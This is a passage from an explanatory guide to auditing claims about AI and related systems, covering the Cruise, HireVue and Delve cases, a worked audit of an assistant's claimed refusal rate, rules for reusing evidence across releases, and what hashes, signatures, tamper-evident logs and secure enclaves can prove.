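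That conclusion should be treated with some caution. Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and although it reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, it interviewed no regulators. It also found second-hand accounts that employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm pointed out that this relief does not prove anyone had planned to hide the dragging. Still, it makes the silence look less like an oversight.

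Cruise later agreed to pay a federal penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Two months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results. The CPUC separately fined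 the company $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. Both could be true if the conclusion was about the oral briefings, as Cruise had presented it, because the criminal charge concerned the written report. But the law firm's wording covered Cruise's dealings with regulators generally. Anyone who relied on the firm's report alone would have had a milder view of the case than the one Cruise later accepted.

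Sending the video did not excuse the reports either. In an AI audit, a company can likewise hand over thousands of files and still leave the worst event out of the summary. An auditor who accepts the summary because the files are available is in much the same position as one who never received them.

### HireVue and its "representative" audit

HireVue's software scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and short games. On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that an outside audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. HireVue disclosed in the announcement that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case". In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's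 chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), also called the assessment representative.

The available evidence was ORCAA's eight-page report, which people could read after signing a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The sentence HireVue quoted appears in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). But ORCAA also wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it examined was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business.

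ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging use, which was sensible because auditors learn more from hard cases. But the audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, a different product that predicted outcomes the client chose, such as sales or how long a new employee would stay. Even if software that passes a hard test should pass easier ones, software that scores "adaptability" fairly may still be unfair when it predicts sales.

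For its algorithmic audit of HireVue, ORCAA read the company's documents and asked staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing candidates how the software could fail them. It then discussed the most serious concerns with HireVue and listed steps to address them. It did not examine the algorithms' training data or code, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue told The Markup that it had not limited ORCAA's access.

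HireVue itself had tested for bias before the audit. Its main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which compares the pass rates of the lowest- and highest-scoring groups:

adverse impact ratio = lowest group's pass rate / highest group's pass rate

If 70% of women and 75% of men pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93. When the sample was large enough, HireVue treated any ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant difference, in line with a rule of thumb in US employment law. These pass rates are ORCAA's illustration, and its report contains no measured ratio for any real assessment. ORCAA also concluded, again without giving figures, that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. Even if that is correct, the software would reproduce any bias in the reviewers' scores.

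The audit did lead to some changes. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech for the software. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers were a main cause. HireVue began to score them by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human reviewer. Closing this gap does not show whether the algorithm scored those answers fairly.

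ORCAA listed some other fixes as complete and others as in progress or planned. It accepted HireVue's word on their status without checking it. ORCAA disclosed this in its report, but a reader of the press release would not have known that part of the audit relied on HireVue's own account.

Journalists and researchers found the gap between the audit and the announcement by comparing the two documents, without needing a leak or a subpoena. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution wrote in Fast Company (reposted by Low, 2021) that HireVue seemed more interested in good press than in examining itself. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that using ORCAA's careful analysis as marketing undermined the whole field.

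HireVue replied, correctly, that it had published the report and that its press release had specified the scenario. Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the two companies had chosen a representative one that overlapped substantially with what most candidates took. Calling it representative turned a result about one use into a claim about the company's software. O'Neil said she could not comment on the audit. ORCAA's written qualification deserves more weight than HireVue's later explanation on whether the use was representative, because ORCAA wrote it before the dispute and had no obvious reason to understate its own work.

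HireVue later commissioned a broader audit. According to its announcement, another firm, DCI Consulting Group, began testing HireVue's algorithms in 2023 for race and gender bias across several job levels and uses.

### Delve and the allegations of fabricated evidence

Delve sells compliance services, and the dispute about it concerns security certification, not the behaviour of an AI model. In 2026 the company faced allegations that evidence and auditors' conclusions had been written in advance. It also allegedly advertised integrations, software connections that are supposed to collect evidence directly from a customer's systems, some of which held manual screenshots instead. Delve denied the allegations. Neither the allegations nor the denial can be verified without the records.

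Security certificates matter in AI audits because auditors often rely on them for questions outside their expertise, as ORCAA did in its audit of HireVue. When people raised the risk of candidates' videos leaking, ORCAA noted that HireVue held several security certifications and accepted the company's assurances, because cybersecurity was not ORCAA's field. Nothing suggests that those certificates were false, but an auditor in ORCAA's position could not tell a certificate based on real tests from one whose conclusion was written before any testing.

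Weak security could also affect evidence about the model. If a certificate is an auditor's only reason to think that nobody has deleted entries from a chatbot's logs, and the evidence behind the certificate was fabricated, the auditor's count of unsafe answers may be wrong even if the calculations are correct. Manual screenshots would be a lesser problem than fabricated evidence, but somebody still chooses which ones the auditor sees.

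### Three different checks

Cruise's video was genuine, so checking it for forgery would not have revealed the problem. The written account stopped too early, and NHTSA found the omission by watching the rest of the recording. For an AI incident, the equivalent is to read the whole log, including what the system did after the event the company describes.

In the HireVue case, comparing the announcement with the auditor's statement of scope was enough to expose the problem, without any technical access. Finding out whether the custom assessments were fair would have required testing them.

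Neither check would be much use against the kind of fabrication alleged at Delve, because if one party wrote both the evidence and the conclusion, the two would agree and the scope could be clear. An auditor would have to get records directly from the customer's systems, ask the certifying auditor what work it had done, and find out whether the conclusion was written before the evidence.

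## How do auditors trace a claim back to its records?

An auditor traces a claim back to the underlying records, then works forward from the records to see whether the claim leaves anything out. Financial auditors do this routinely. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* requires them to reconcile the figures in a company's accounts with the accounting records. AI auditors have to adapt such rules for themselves because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems.

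Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office work. Its evaluation report, dated 20 October, contains the sentence "The assistant refused 98% of harmful requests (1,000 prompts)", and an auditor has to check whether that is true.

### Pinning down the claim and the release

The sentence is too vague to check because "the assistant" could mean any release and 98% could be 97.5% rounded up. The company says it promised customers a minimum of 98%, so the auditor writes the claim down as "In the company's test of 1,000 harmful prompts, the release now on sale refused at least 98.0%." The company and the auditor also agree that an answer that gives a warning and then the harmful instructions is not a refusal.

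The auditor should settle these points before anyone opens the log. Once the log is open, the company has a reason to prefer whichever reading fits the results, and the auditor may be tempted to do the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which the auditor fixes the question, the measure and the standard for success in advance.

Next, the auditor asks for the deployment history. The company currently sells release 8, which replaced release 7 on 8 October and has a new system prompt. The auditor records its model identifier, system prompt, filter versions and settings, because "release 8" is only the company's label and would stay the same even if the supplier changed the model.

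### Getting the records and learning how they were made

The auditor asks for the file of prompts, the program that sent them, the log of full answers, the grading program and its labels, and the calculation behind the 98% figure. The auditor also asks whether a program saved each item during the test or someone put it together later.

Working out which records could settle a claim takes some thought. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, an AI companion they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita's account of itself included claims that it remembered its users and changed through its conversations with them. Its memory had three layers: facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a story of how Lita itself had changed. In the last two layers, the software was supposed to strengthen an old entry whenever a new observation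 matched it. But the matching test split text at spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the strengthening never happened.

The users couldn't see this. They rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations above the midpoint of the scale, which was fair, because the layer that stored facts did work. One of the researchers had checked a description of Lita against the stored memories four months before the audit uncovered the fault, but a copy of a memory's contents doesn't show which entries the software threw away or failed to strengthen. To find those, the researchers needed the log of every write to memory and the source code.

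Ikeda and Ishikawa mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The "unresolved" option keeps an auditor from treating missing evidence as a pass or a failure. Their audit covered one small system that they had built, and an outsider could not have done it without the same access.

### Checking dates, identifiers and authors

The log of the refusal test runs from 6 to 9 October, before the date of the report, as it should. But the company switched releases on 8 October. Each of the 940 entries has a release number, and 300 are for release 7 and 640 for release 8.

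The auditor also finds that the engineer who ran the test wrote the report and can edit the log. That is common in a small team and doesn't suggest dishonesty, but it is a reason to get a second record from someone else. The model's supplier, whose record has only the total, confirms that the company sent 1,000 test requests that week, so the log is 60 entries short.

### Tracing in both directions

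Going from the summary to the records, the auditor looks for the support behind the 98%. The log contains 921 refusals in 940 completed runs, which is 97.98%. The PCAOB calls this kind of check recalculation, and all it confirms is the arithmetic. As with the radiology study, a correct calculation can't repair the wrong inputs, and here the inputs come from two releases:

| Release | Completed runs | Refusals | Refusal rate |
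|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (withdrawn) | 300 | 297 | 99.0% |
| 8 (on sale) | 640 | 624 | 97.5% |
| Both | 940 | 921 | 98.0% |

The gap between the releases could easily be chance, and the releases also received different prompts. But the claim is about release 8, so only that release's runs count, and the auditor doesn't need to show that it is worse.

The split may also have left release 8 with no prompts about a topic such as weapons, and the percentages would not show the gap. This could have happened if the test program worked through the prompts in order and the file is sorted by topic.

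To test completeness, the auditor works from the records to the summary, starting with the file of 1,000 prompts and looking for a run of each. Sixty prompts have no run because the test program dropped every run that ended in an error, without recording which release it was on.

It would be a mistake to assume that the lost runs resemble the others. Refusals are usually short, whereas a detailed harmful answer is long and more likely to hit a time limit. The safest approach is to work out the extremes, on the assumption that all 60 ran on release 8:

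lowest possible rate = 624 / (640 + 60) = 89.1%

highest possible rate = (624 + 60) / (640 + 60) = 97.7%

If some of the 60 ran on release 7, the rate for release 8 still falls within this range. The 98% claim therefore fails even if every lost run was a refusal.

The company could have avoided this uncertainty by keeping the errors. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing AI research agents in which every attempt that starts stays in the record, including timeouts, invalid outputs and computer failures.

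Logs of real use are harder to test for completeness because the auditor has no file of prompts to count them against. The auditor can look for gaps in the conversation numbers or compare the total with the supplier's bill. Records can also disappear for innocent reasons. Gomez, Buick and colleagues' paper on internal audit includes a made-up finding in which a company routinely deleted conversation data before anyone could investigate an incident.

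If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors can, with a fair process for settling disputes. That seems right for a refusal, but harsh for a company that lost 60 runs through careless programming. For the lost runs, the range is the better answer because it already includes the worst possibility.

### Regrading a sample

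The auditor has so far accepted the company's labels. To check them, the auditor randomly selects 100 of release 8's 624 recorded refusals and reads the full answers. Four are not refusals, because the assistant went on to help after using a phrase such as "I can't help with that", which the grading program had searched for.

If 4% of all 624 labels are wrong, about 25 of the runs labeled refusals weren't refusals. That leaves 599 refusals in 640 completed runs, an estimated rate of 93.6%. Four errors in 100 gives only a rough error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 9.8%, so the refusal rate is probably between 88% and 96%.

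The auditor also reads all 16 answers that the program marked as failures, since a wrong label would be unfair to the company. Suppose all 16 labels are correct.

The 100 answers have to be a random sample. Under AS 1105, auditors may select items because they look suspicious, but cannot project the results to the rest. If this auditor had picked the 100 oddest answers, finding four errors would be weak evidence about the other 524.

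Grading faults like this one can stay hidden because the final score looks normal. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found several in their own tests of two small open models on five safety benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, their grading program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's written responses and marked the other 56% wrong. They also used a program that detected refusals by matching ten word patterns, and had never checked how many refusals it missed.

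Another fault was in the scoring program. The researchers had reworded test questions to see whether the scores changed, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored one type of change completely on two of the benchmarks. A check of the prompts in another part of the software did not reveal this, because nearly all the changes had gone through there. An auditor who regrades answers should therefore look at the exact text that reached the model and the grader. This was a single small case study, so it shows that such faults happen but not how often.

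### Rerunning a sample

Reperformance can reveal problems that would not appear in any log, such as a test account with stricter filters than customers get. Suppose the company allows the auditor 200 requests. The auditor creates an ordinary customer account, picks 200 of the 640 prompts at random, sends them to release 8 and grades the answers by hand. The assistant refuses 188, or 94%.

The rerun's result is close to the regraded estimate of 93.6%, so nothing suggests that the company tested under special conditions. A sample of 200 is accurate only to within about three percentage points, and individual answers may differ from the log because the model's choice of words is partly random. If the rerun had produced 80%, the auditor would have needed to find out what was different about the company's test.

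With unlimited requests, auditors could put all 1,000 prompts to release 8, which would be the best way to learn how the assistant behaves now. They would still need the old log to check the company's account of its October test, because a good result on a new test in November wouldn't make that account true.

### Comparing the releases and writing the conclusion

Before finishing, the auditor compares the model identifier, system prompt, filters and settings recorded in the test with those in use on that day. Brundage and colleagues include this check among the auditor's duties. For files the company holds, such as its system prompt, hashes make the comparison exact. In this case everything matches, and the auditor writes:

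> As of 16 November, the records contradict the claim that release 8 refused at least 98% of 1,000 harmful prompts. Release 8 received at most 700 of them. Even if every lost run was a refusal and every label is right, it refused 97.7% of those. After regrading, the estimated refusal rate for its 640 completed runs is 93.6% (95% interval: 88% to 96%). How it would respond to the 300 prompts that only release 7 received is unknown. This finding applies to release 8 with the system prompt, filters and settings listed in the appendix.

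The auditor should attach the list of sampled runs, the regraded labels and the reasons for each disputed one. Brundage and colleagues want another auditor with the same access to be able to repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion. The company should also get a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, for instance by finding the 60 lost runs in a backup. The company's response should go into the audit file, so that readers can see its objections and how the auditor handled them.

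### Records for other kinds of claim

Auditors can trace a refusal rate to an obvious set of records, but claims about how a company is run, such as "the board reviews every dangerous model", need different records. An appendix to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of evidence from each stage of an AI system's life, with a test for each.

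| Stage | Evidence | Type of information | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework and governance charter | Structural | Find documented cases where the framework stopped or changed a release |
| Governance | Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee | Structural | See whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Governance | Numerical limits on acceptable risk | Structural | Compare actual release decisions with the limits |
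| Training data | Records of where data came from and how it changed | Procedural | Trace a worrying output back to its source |
| Training data | Privacy impact assessments | Procedural | Check that the company handled deletion requests on time |
| Training data | Logs of filtered content | Procedural | Confirm that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content |
| Development | Saved copies of unreleased model weights | Technical | Check cryptographically that the evaluated version is the deployed one |
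| Development | Change logs for code and settings | Technical | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| Development | Bias test reports | Technical | Check that the company dealt with problems before release |
| Evaluation before release | Full reports of attempts to break the safeguards | Operational | Check that repairs fix the cause and not just the prompts that worked |
| Evaluation before release | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Technical | Confirm that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the abilities |
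| Monitoring after release | Usage and security logs | Technical | Investigate attacks that the safeguards blocked |
| Monitoring after release | Incident reports | Operational | Check that incidents led to changes in the model, safeguards or policy |

The four types of information support different conclusions. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company intends to govern safety. Procedural information lets an auditor judge whether the safeguards are well designed. The auditor needs operational information, such as interviews and incident records, to tell whether staff follow the procedures. Gomez and colleagues argue that without technical information, an auditor can give no assurance about the model itself and much less assurance about the systems around it.

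The tests are good at exposing a policy that exists only on paper. For example, a safety framework that has never delayed or changed a release may be too weak to matter, or perhaps no release has come near its limits. But many of the tests start from a document the company already has, so they can miss events that were never documented. An auditor who confirms that every incident report led to a repair will not discover an incident that nobody reported. To find one, the auditor has to start with the usage logs or users' complaints and look for the matching report.

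Gomez and colleagues based the table on professional standards and published research, and did not test it at an AI company. Auditors can best use it as a list of what to ask for, and they would still need a completeness test for almost every row.

### When can auditors reuse evidence from an earlier release?

The office assistant's maker might object that the 300 runs on release 7 should still count because the two releases are nearly the same. Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and financial auditors don't do it either.

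Auditors mostly have to decide whether old evidence still holds when they test controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. Under ISA (UK) 330, an auditor who wants to rely on last year's test of a control must first find out whether the control has changed significantly. To do this, the auditor has to ask staff and also observe the control or inspect records of it. If a change affects the old evidence, the auditor tests the control again. Otherwise, the auditor must test it at least once every three audits, and must test some controls every year. Controls over significant risks must always be tested in the current period.

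American rules are more lenient with automated controls, because software isn't prone to human lapses. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets an auditor rely on an earlier test, called a baseline, after verifying that the program hasn't changed since. The company's controls over program changes and access must also be working. The auditor has to consider the data and settings the program uses, since unchanged code that calculates interest will still give wrong answers if someone has altered the table of rates. The auditor must eventually set a new baseline. The standard sets no interval for this, but Compact's *Benchmarking IT application controls*, a 2008 guide for practitioners, suggests three years.

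Three years is far too long for most AI systems, and this approach suits only some of their parts. It suits a keyword filter that the company wrote itself, which is much like the accounting software these rules were written for, but not a model on a supplier's servers, because the customer can't verify that the model has stayed the same. AS 2201 has a separate procedure for old reports about an outside supplier, in which the auditor first asks the company's managers about changes at the supplier. This helps little with version drift, because the managers may not know about it.

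Compact also notes that repeating a very quick test may take less work than proving that nothing has changed. For example, reusing earlier results saves little when the test consists of sending 1,000 prompts to a chatbot and grading the answers by program. Reuse saves far more on tests that need weeks of computing or scarce experts.

### Six conditions, and a study of 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when an old result can stand in for a new test. In their scheme, a result is valid for a new release if:

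- someone with the authority to issue the result signed it, and the signature is genuine;
- the rules for that test are the same as when it ran;
- the release has the same intended use, setting and risk level;
- everything on the test's list of dependencies, such as data, code and settings, is identical;
- the result has not passed its expiry date;
- the result was a pass.

They wrote a program, called a gate, that blocks a release unless every required test has a valid result. They then tried nine ways of getting bad evidence past it, such as editing a failed result, reusing a result from a different deployment, or having a team approve its own work. The gate stopped eight. A simpler gate that checked signatures, but not who had signed or which version the result described, stopped three. A gate that relied on the company's own schedule of tests stopped one.

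The manipulation that got through changed how a fairness test defined its groups. Nobody had listed that definition among the test's dependencies, so every item on the list still matched. No gate that relies on the list can catch a change to an unlisted dependency, and such a change can happen without any intent to deceive.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing machine-learning work, to see how often dependency lists are incomplete. A DVC pipeline consists of stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. Each stage has a list of the files and settings it depends on. If nothing on the list has changed, DVC keeps the old result instead of running the stage again.

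The researchers collected 714 pipelines and went through 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) in order. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would have rerun and compared this with an analysis of the code itself, which followed every local module a stage imported and the settings files it named. If the code or settings behind a stage had changed but DVC would have kept the old result, they counted it as stale reuse.

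DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but it also led to the reuse of stale results in 3.3% of commits. Those commits came from 31% of pipelines. Counting changes to the surrounding software, such as new library versions, would raise the 3.3% figure to 13.2%, but nobody can tell from the code alone how many of those changes mattered.

Among the results that DVC would have reused, stale ones were most common in evaluation stages, which produce the evidence an auditor would want. The rate was 4.9% for evaluation, 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

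Many stale results would have been harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36, but the change would plausibly have altered the result in only 14. On that basis, about 1.2% of commits involved a stale result that was probably wrong. They also tried to run 40 flagged stages before and after the change. Only three gave a usable comparison, and the output differed in one. Most of the others failed for reasons such as missing files or software, which shows how hard it can be to repeat other people's tests.

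One pipeline in the study belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses it to estimate home values. Until August 2024, the pipeline's dependency lists left out the scripts that its stages ran. In January 2024, staff corrected an error in the evaluation script. Just before calculating how evenly the office valued properties, the script had capped estimated values at 1 instead of making 1 the minimum. Because the script wasn't listed as a dependency, DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction.

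The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits made before the office added the scripts, and in none of the 141 made afterwards. It can't show whether the office ever relied on a stale figure, because staff may have rerun the stage by hand.

### Making reuse safer

Building the lists automatically worked best. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added to each stage's list every module its code imports, stale reuse fell from 3.3% of commits to 0.4%, and this method still avoided 81.6% of stage runs. A stricter rule, which reran everything after any change to a code or settings file that no stage had listed, was no safer and avoided only 45.3% of stage runs.

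An auditor can also rerun some of the reused tests at random. If the auditor repeats a share r of them at each release, the chance that a test with an incomplete list escapes n releases is:

chance of escape = (1 − r)^n

With a rerun rate r of 10%, a faulty list has about a 12% chance of going undetected through 20 releases. This assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault, which it won't if the change made no difference. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and repairing each list when its fault was found removed at most 22% of the stale commits, because new gaps kept appearing. A single discrepancy therefore suggests that the other lists may be wrong too.

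Public DVC projects include coursework and hobby projects, and a commit is not a release, so these rates can't be applied to a large AI company. They are also lower bounds, since the analysis missed some kinds of dependency. A bigger difference for chatbot audits is that all the dependencies the study could check were files in the project, while the office assistant depends on a model that its maker rents. No automatic list can include a change that the supplier makes on its own servers. With a rented model, auditors can therefore rarely be confident that every dependency is identical, as the condition requires, and they have to rely heavily on a short expiry date.

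The objection about the 300 runs fails because release 8 has a new system prompt, and the results of a refusal test depend on the system prompt. If release 8 had changed only the colour of the assistant's buttons, the company would have had a good case for keeping the old results.

### Findings that lapse

The same reasoning applies to the auditor's own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list, with each finding, the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the model, along with the kinds of change that would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. A simpler version is to give every finding an end date.

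Auditors would decide how often to check something by how fast it changes. Governance and safety culture need a thorough review once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents should also trigger reviews, and automated monitoring should cover settings and the model's behaviour through the API. Companies would warn auditors about planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

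Other industries already work similarly. Companies with information security certificates must maintain their safeguards continuously, and an aviation firm must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI products change more often, and their behaviour can shift gradually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should be before it requires a new certificate.

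That gap is the main weakness of the proposal. If the finding on the office assistant lapsed after any edit to the system prompt, a company that edits its prompt every week would almost never have a valid audit, and customers would soon ignore the warnings. If the finding lapsed only after "major" changes, the company would usually decide what was major, and it might get that wrong, as Anthropic did with the limit on the length of Claude Code's answers.

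A reasonable compromise would be to list what each finding depends on. The refusal rate depends on the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, whereas a finding about the board's minutes depends on none of them and could remain valid for a year. After an edit to the system prompt, the auditor could rerun a few hundred prompts and restore the refusal-rate finding if the rate had not changed. The lists would have gaps, as the DVC lists did, so findings would still need an end date.

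A lapsed finding remains true of the release the auditor examined, but the claim is unresolved again for the new release. People who still have the old report are hard to notify. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public website with each company's latest audit conclusions, updated when something important changes. Until something like it exists, the report needs to state the conditions on its first page, next to the result, so that anyone who copies the figure will have seen them.

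## What can hashes, signatures and model-identity tests prove?

The auditor of the office assistant used hashes to compare the system prompt from the test with the one in use. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If two hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

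A matching hash shows only that the file is identical to the one originally hashed. The auditor still needs to know that the original hash came from the prompt the company used in its test, and that nobody has replaced the hash since.

Hashes also let an auditor check that a file hasn't changed, without holding a copy. A hospital that can't let patient records leave the building can give the auditor their hashes in March and show the records on site in June. If the hashes still match, the records are the same as in March.

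### Signatures and timestamps

To sign a file digitally, a person or company applies a secret key to the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The signature shows who vouched for the file, provided the signer controls who can use the key. It doesn't make the contents true. If the office assistant's maker had signed its evaluation report, the 98% claim would still have been wrong, but the company couldn't have denied making it.

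Developers have started to sign model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software lists every file in the model next to its hash, so a single signature can cover the whole set. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

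A signature on a model's files is useful to a company that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers. Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so they can't check the signature. The signature also doesn't cover a system prompt or filter that an operator adds later.

To create a trusted timestamp, an independent service adds the time to a file's hash and signs both, which proves that the file existed by then. If a company gets a timestamp for its evaluation report on the day before a launch, an auditor can rule out that someone wrote or edited that version afterwards. The file may be much older than its timestamp, though, so a timestamp from October doesn't show that the tests took place in October.

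### How a log can reveal later edits

A log keeps growing, so one hash of the finished file comes too late to protect the early entries. In a tamper-evident log, each entry therefore contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a log of three test prompts, with invented four-character hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt 1: refused | none | a41c |
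| 2 | Prompt 2: complied | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Prompt 3: refused | 7be0 | d952 |

The software computes each entry's hash from everything to the left of it in the table. If someone later changes entry 2 to "refused", the auditor's software will compute its hash as 19f3 instead of 7be0, so the auditor will know that the entry has changed. Replacing the stored hash with 19f3 would only move the mismatch to entry 3, which still contains 7be0. Deleting entry 2 would leave entry 3 containing a hash that matches no remaining entry.

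Any consistent new version of the chain would end in a different hash from d952. The auditor can only notice this by knowing the original final hash, so a copy of that hash has to be kept where the company can't alter it, for example with the auditor or a timestamping service.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured how much computing time such a chain takes. AuditWeave is a small software library that logs six kinds of event, from a source document to a person's sign-off, and links each event to the ones it relied on. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and retrieve the evidence behind it in order. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds for a plain, unprotected list, but this adds only about 0.02 seconds to a test of 1,000 prompts. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, so computing time is not a good reason to keep an unprotected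 log.

Nakrani also altered 2,000 chains by editing, moving, deleting or inserting an event, and the software flagged every one. This tested for programming errors, since the mathematics already implies that a chain will reveal such changes. AuditWeave does not yet give the last hash to an outsider, which Nakrani leaves to future work. Until it does, a successful check shows that the log is consistent but can't rule out that someone who controls the storage has rebuilt it.

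AuditWeave also assumes that the software records events accurately and leaves none out. The office assistant's test program dropped 60 failed runs before they reached the log, so a chain of the other 940 entries would have passed every check.

### A valid signature on a record that failed its checks

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record to accompany each answer from an AI system. The record would list the evidence for each claim and state what nobody could assess. They ran six checks on one real record, dated 30 August 2026, from their own organisation's product. The signature was valid, but three checks failed and two produced no result.

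One of the failures was content integrity: the hash of the visible content did not match the signed hash. This can happen without tampering. If a company shows the auditor a version of the record with some fields left out, the software can confirm that the company signed the hash but can't recompute it from the remaining text. An auditor who checked only the signature would have relied on text that had not been linked to it.

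The organisation also computed hashes for 7,230 stored pieces of text and later found no mismatches. It added the hashes after storing the text, so they can't reveal earlier changes. It didn't sign or publish the single hash for the whole set, so the result shows only that the text and hashes in the database were consistent with each other.

Ozturk and Aydiner's negative results are more useful to auditors, because they show how an accurate record can support a wrong conclusion. In one experiment, a search step had to find text that would help a model answer 250 questions. It selected text containing the answer for 221 of them, but in 118 of those the software cut that text before it reached the model. A log of the search would list the right document, and an auditor could assume that the model had read it. A repaired version kept the text in all 221 cases, though that doesn't show that the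 model's answers improved.

Scores inside a signed record can mislead in the same way, since the signature protects the number but doesn't make it a good measure. One score rated how well the evidence supported a claim by counting shared words. Contradicted claims averaged 0.89 and supported ones only 0.78, because a sentence with one wrong date still shares nearly all its words with the source. A separate detector caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test. On answers from live use, it caught only 19 of 59 that contained invented material and wrongly flagged 34 of 137 clean ones.

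All these results come from the developers themselves, and one record from a live product isn't enough to estimate how often others would fail. Ozturk and Aydiner also report no costs, so it isn't clear what keeping such records for every answer would require.

### What secure hardware can attest

The tools so far depend on the company's own software to record events truthfully. Secure hardware can shift part of that trust to the maker of the chip. A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is inside. The chip can also attest, or give signed evidence of, which software the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the steps:

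1. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware to the application.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a key based on secrets that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the chip is genuine.
3. The auditor supplies a new random number, which the signed report must include, so the auditor knows that the report is fresh.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with those of the expected software and sends data to the enclave only if they all match.

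For the last step, somebody has to know the expected hashes. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can compute them. Otherwise the auditor learns that some fixed program is running but not what it does. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with the cloud company.

An attestation can cover the model as well as the program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of its model, serving software and system prompt in a form that outsiders can verify. Customers of such a service could detect many of the version changes that providers now make without announcing them, but not a change to a filter outside the enclave.

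### Trials of enclaves for evaluation

Evaluators have mainly tried enclaves for a different purpose, keeping secrets. Developers don't want to hand over their model's weights, and evaluators don't want developers to see the test questions, because a model trained on them would get an inflated score.

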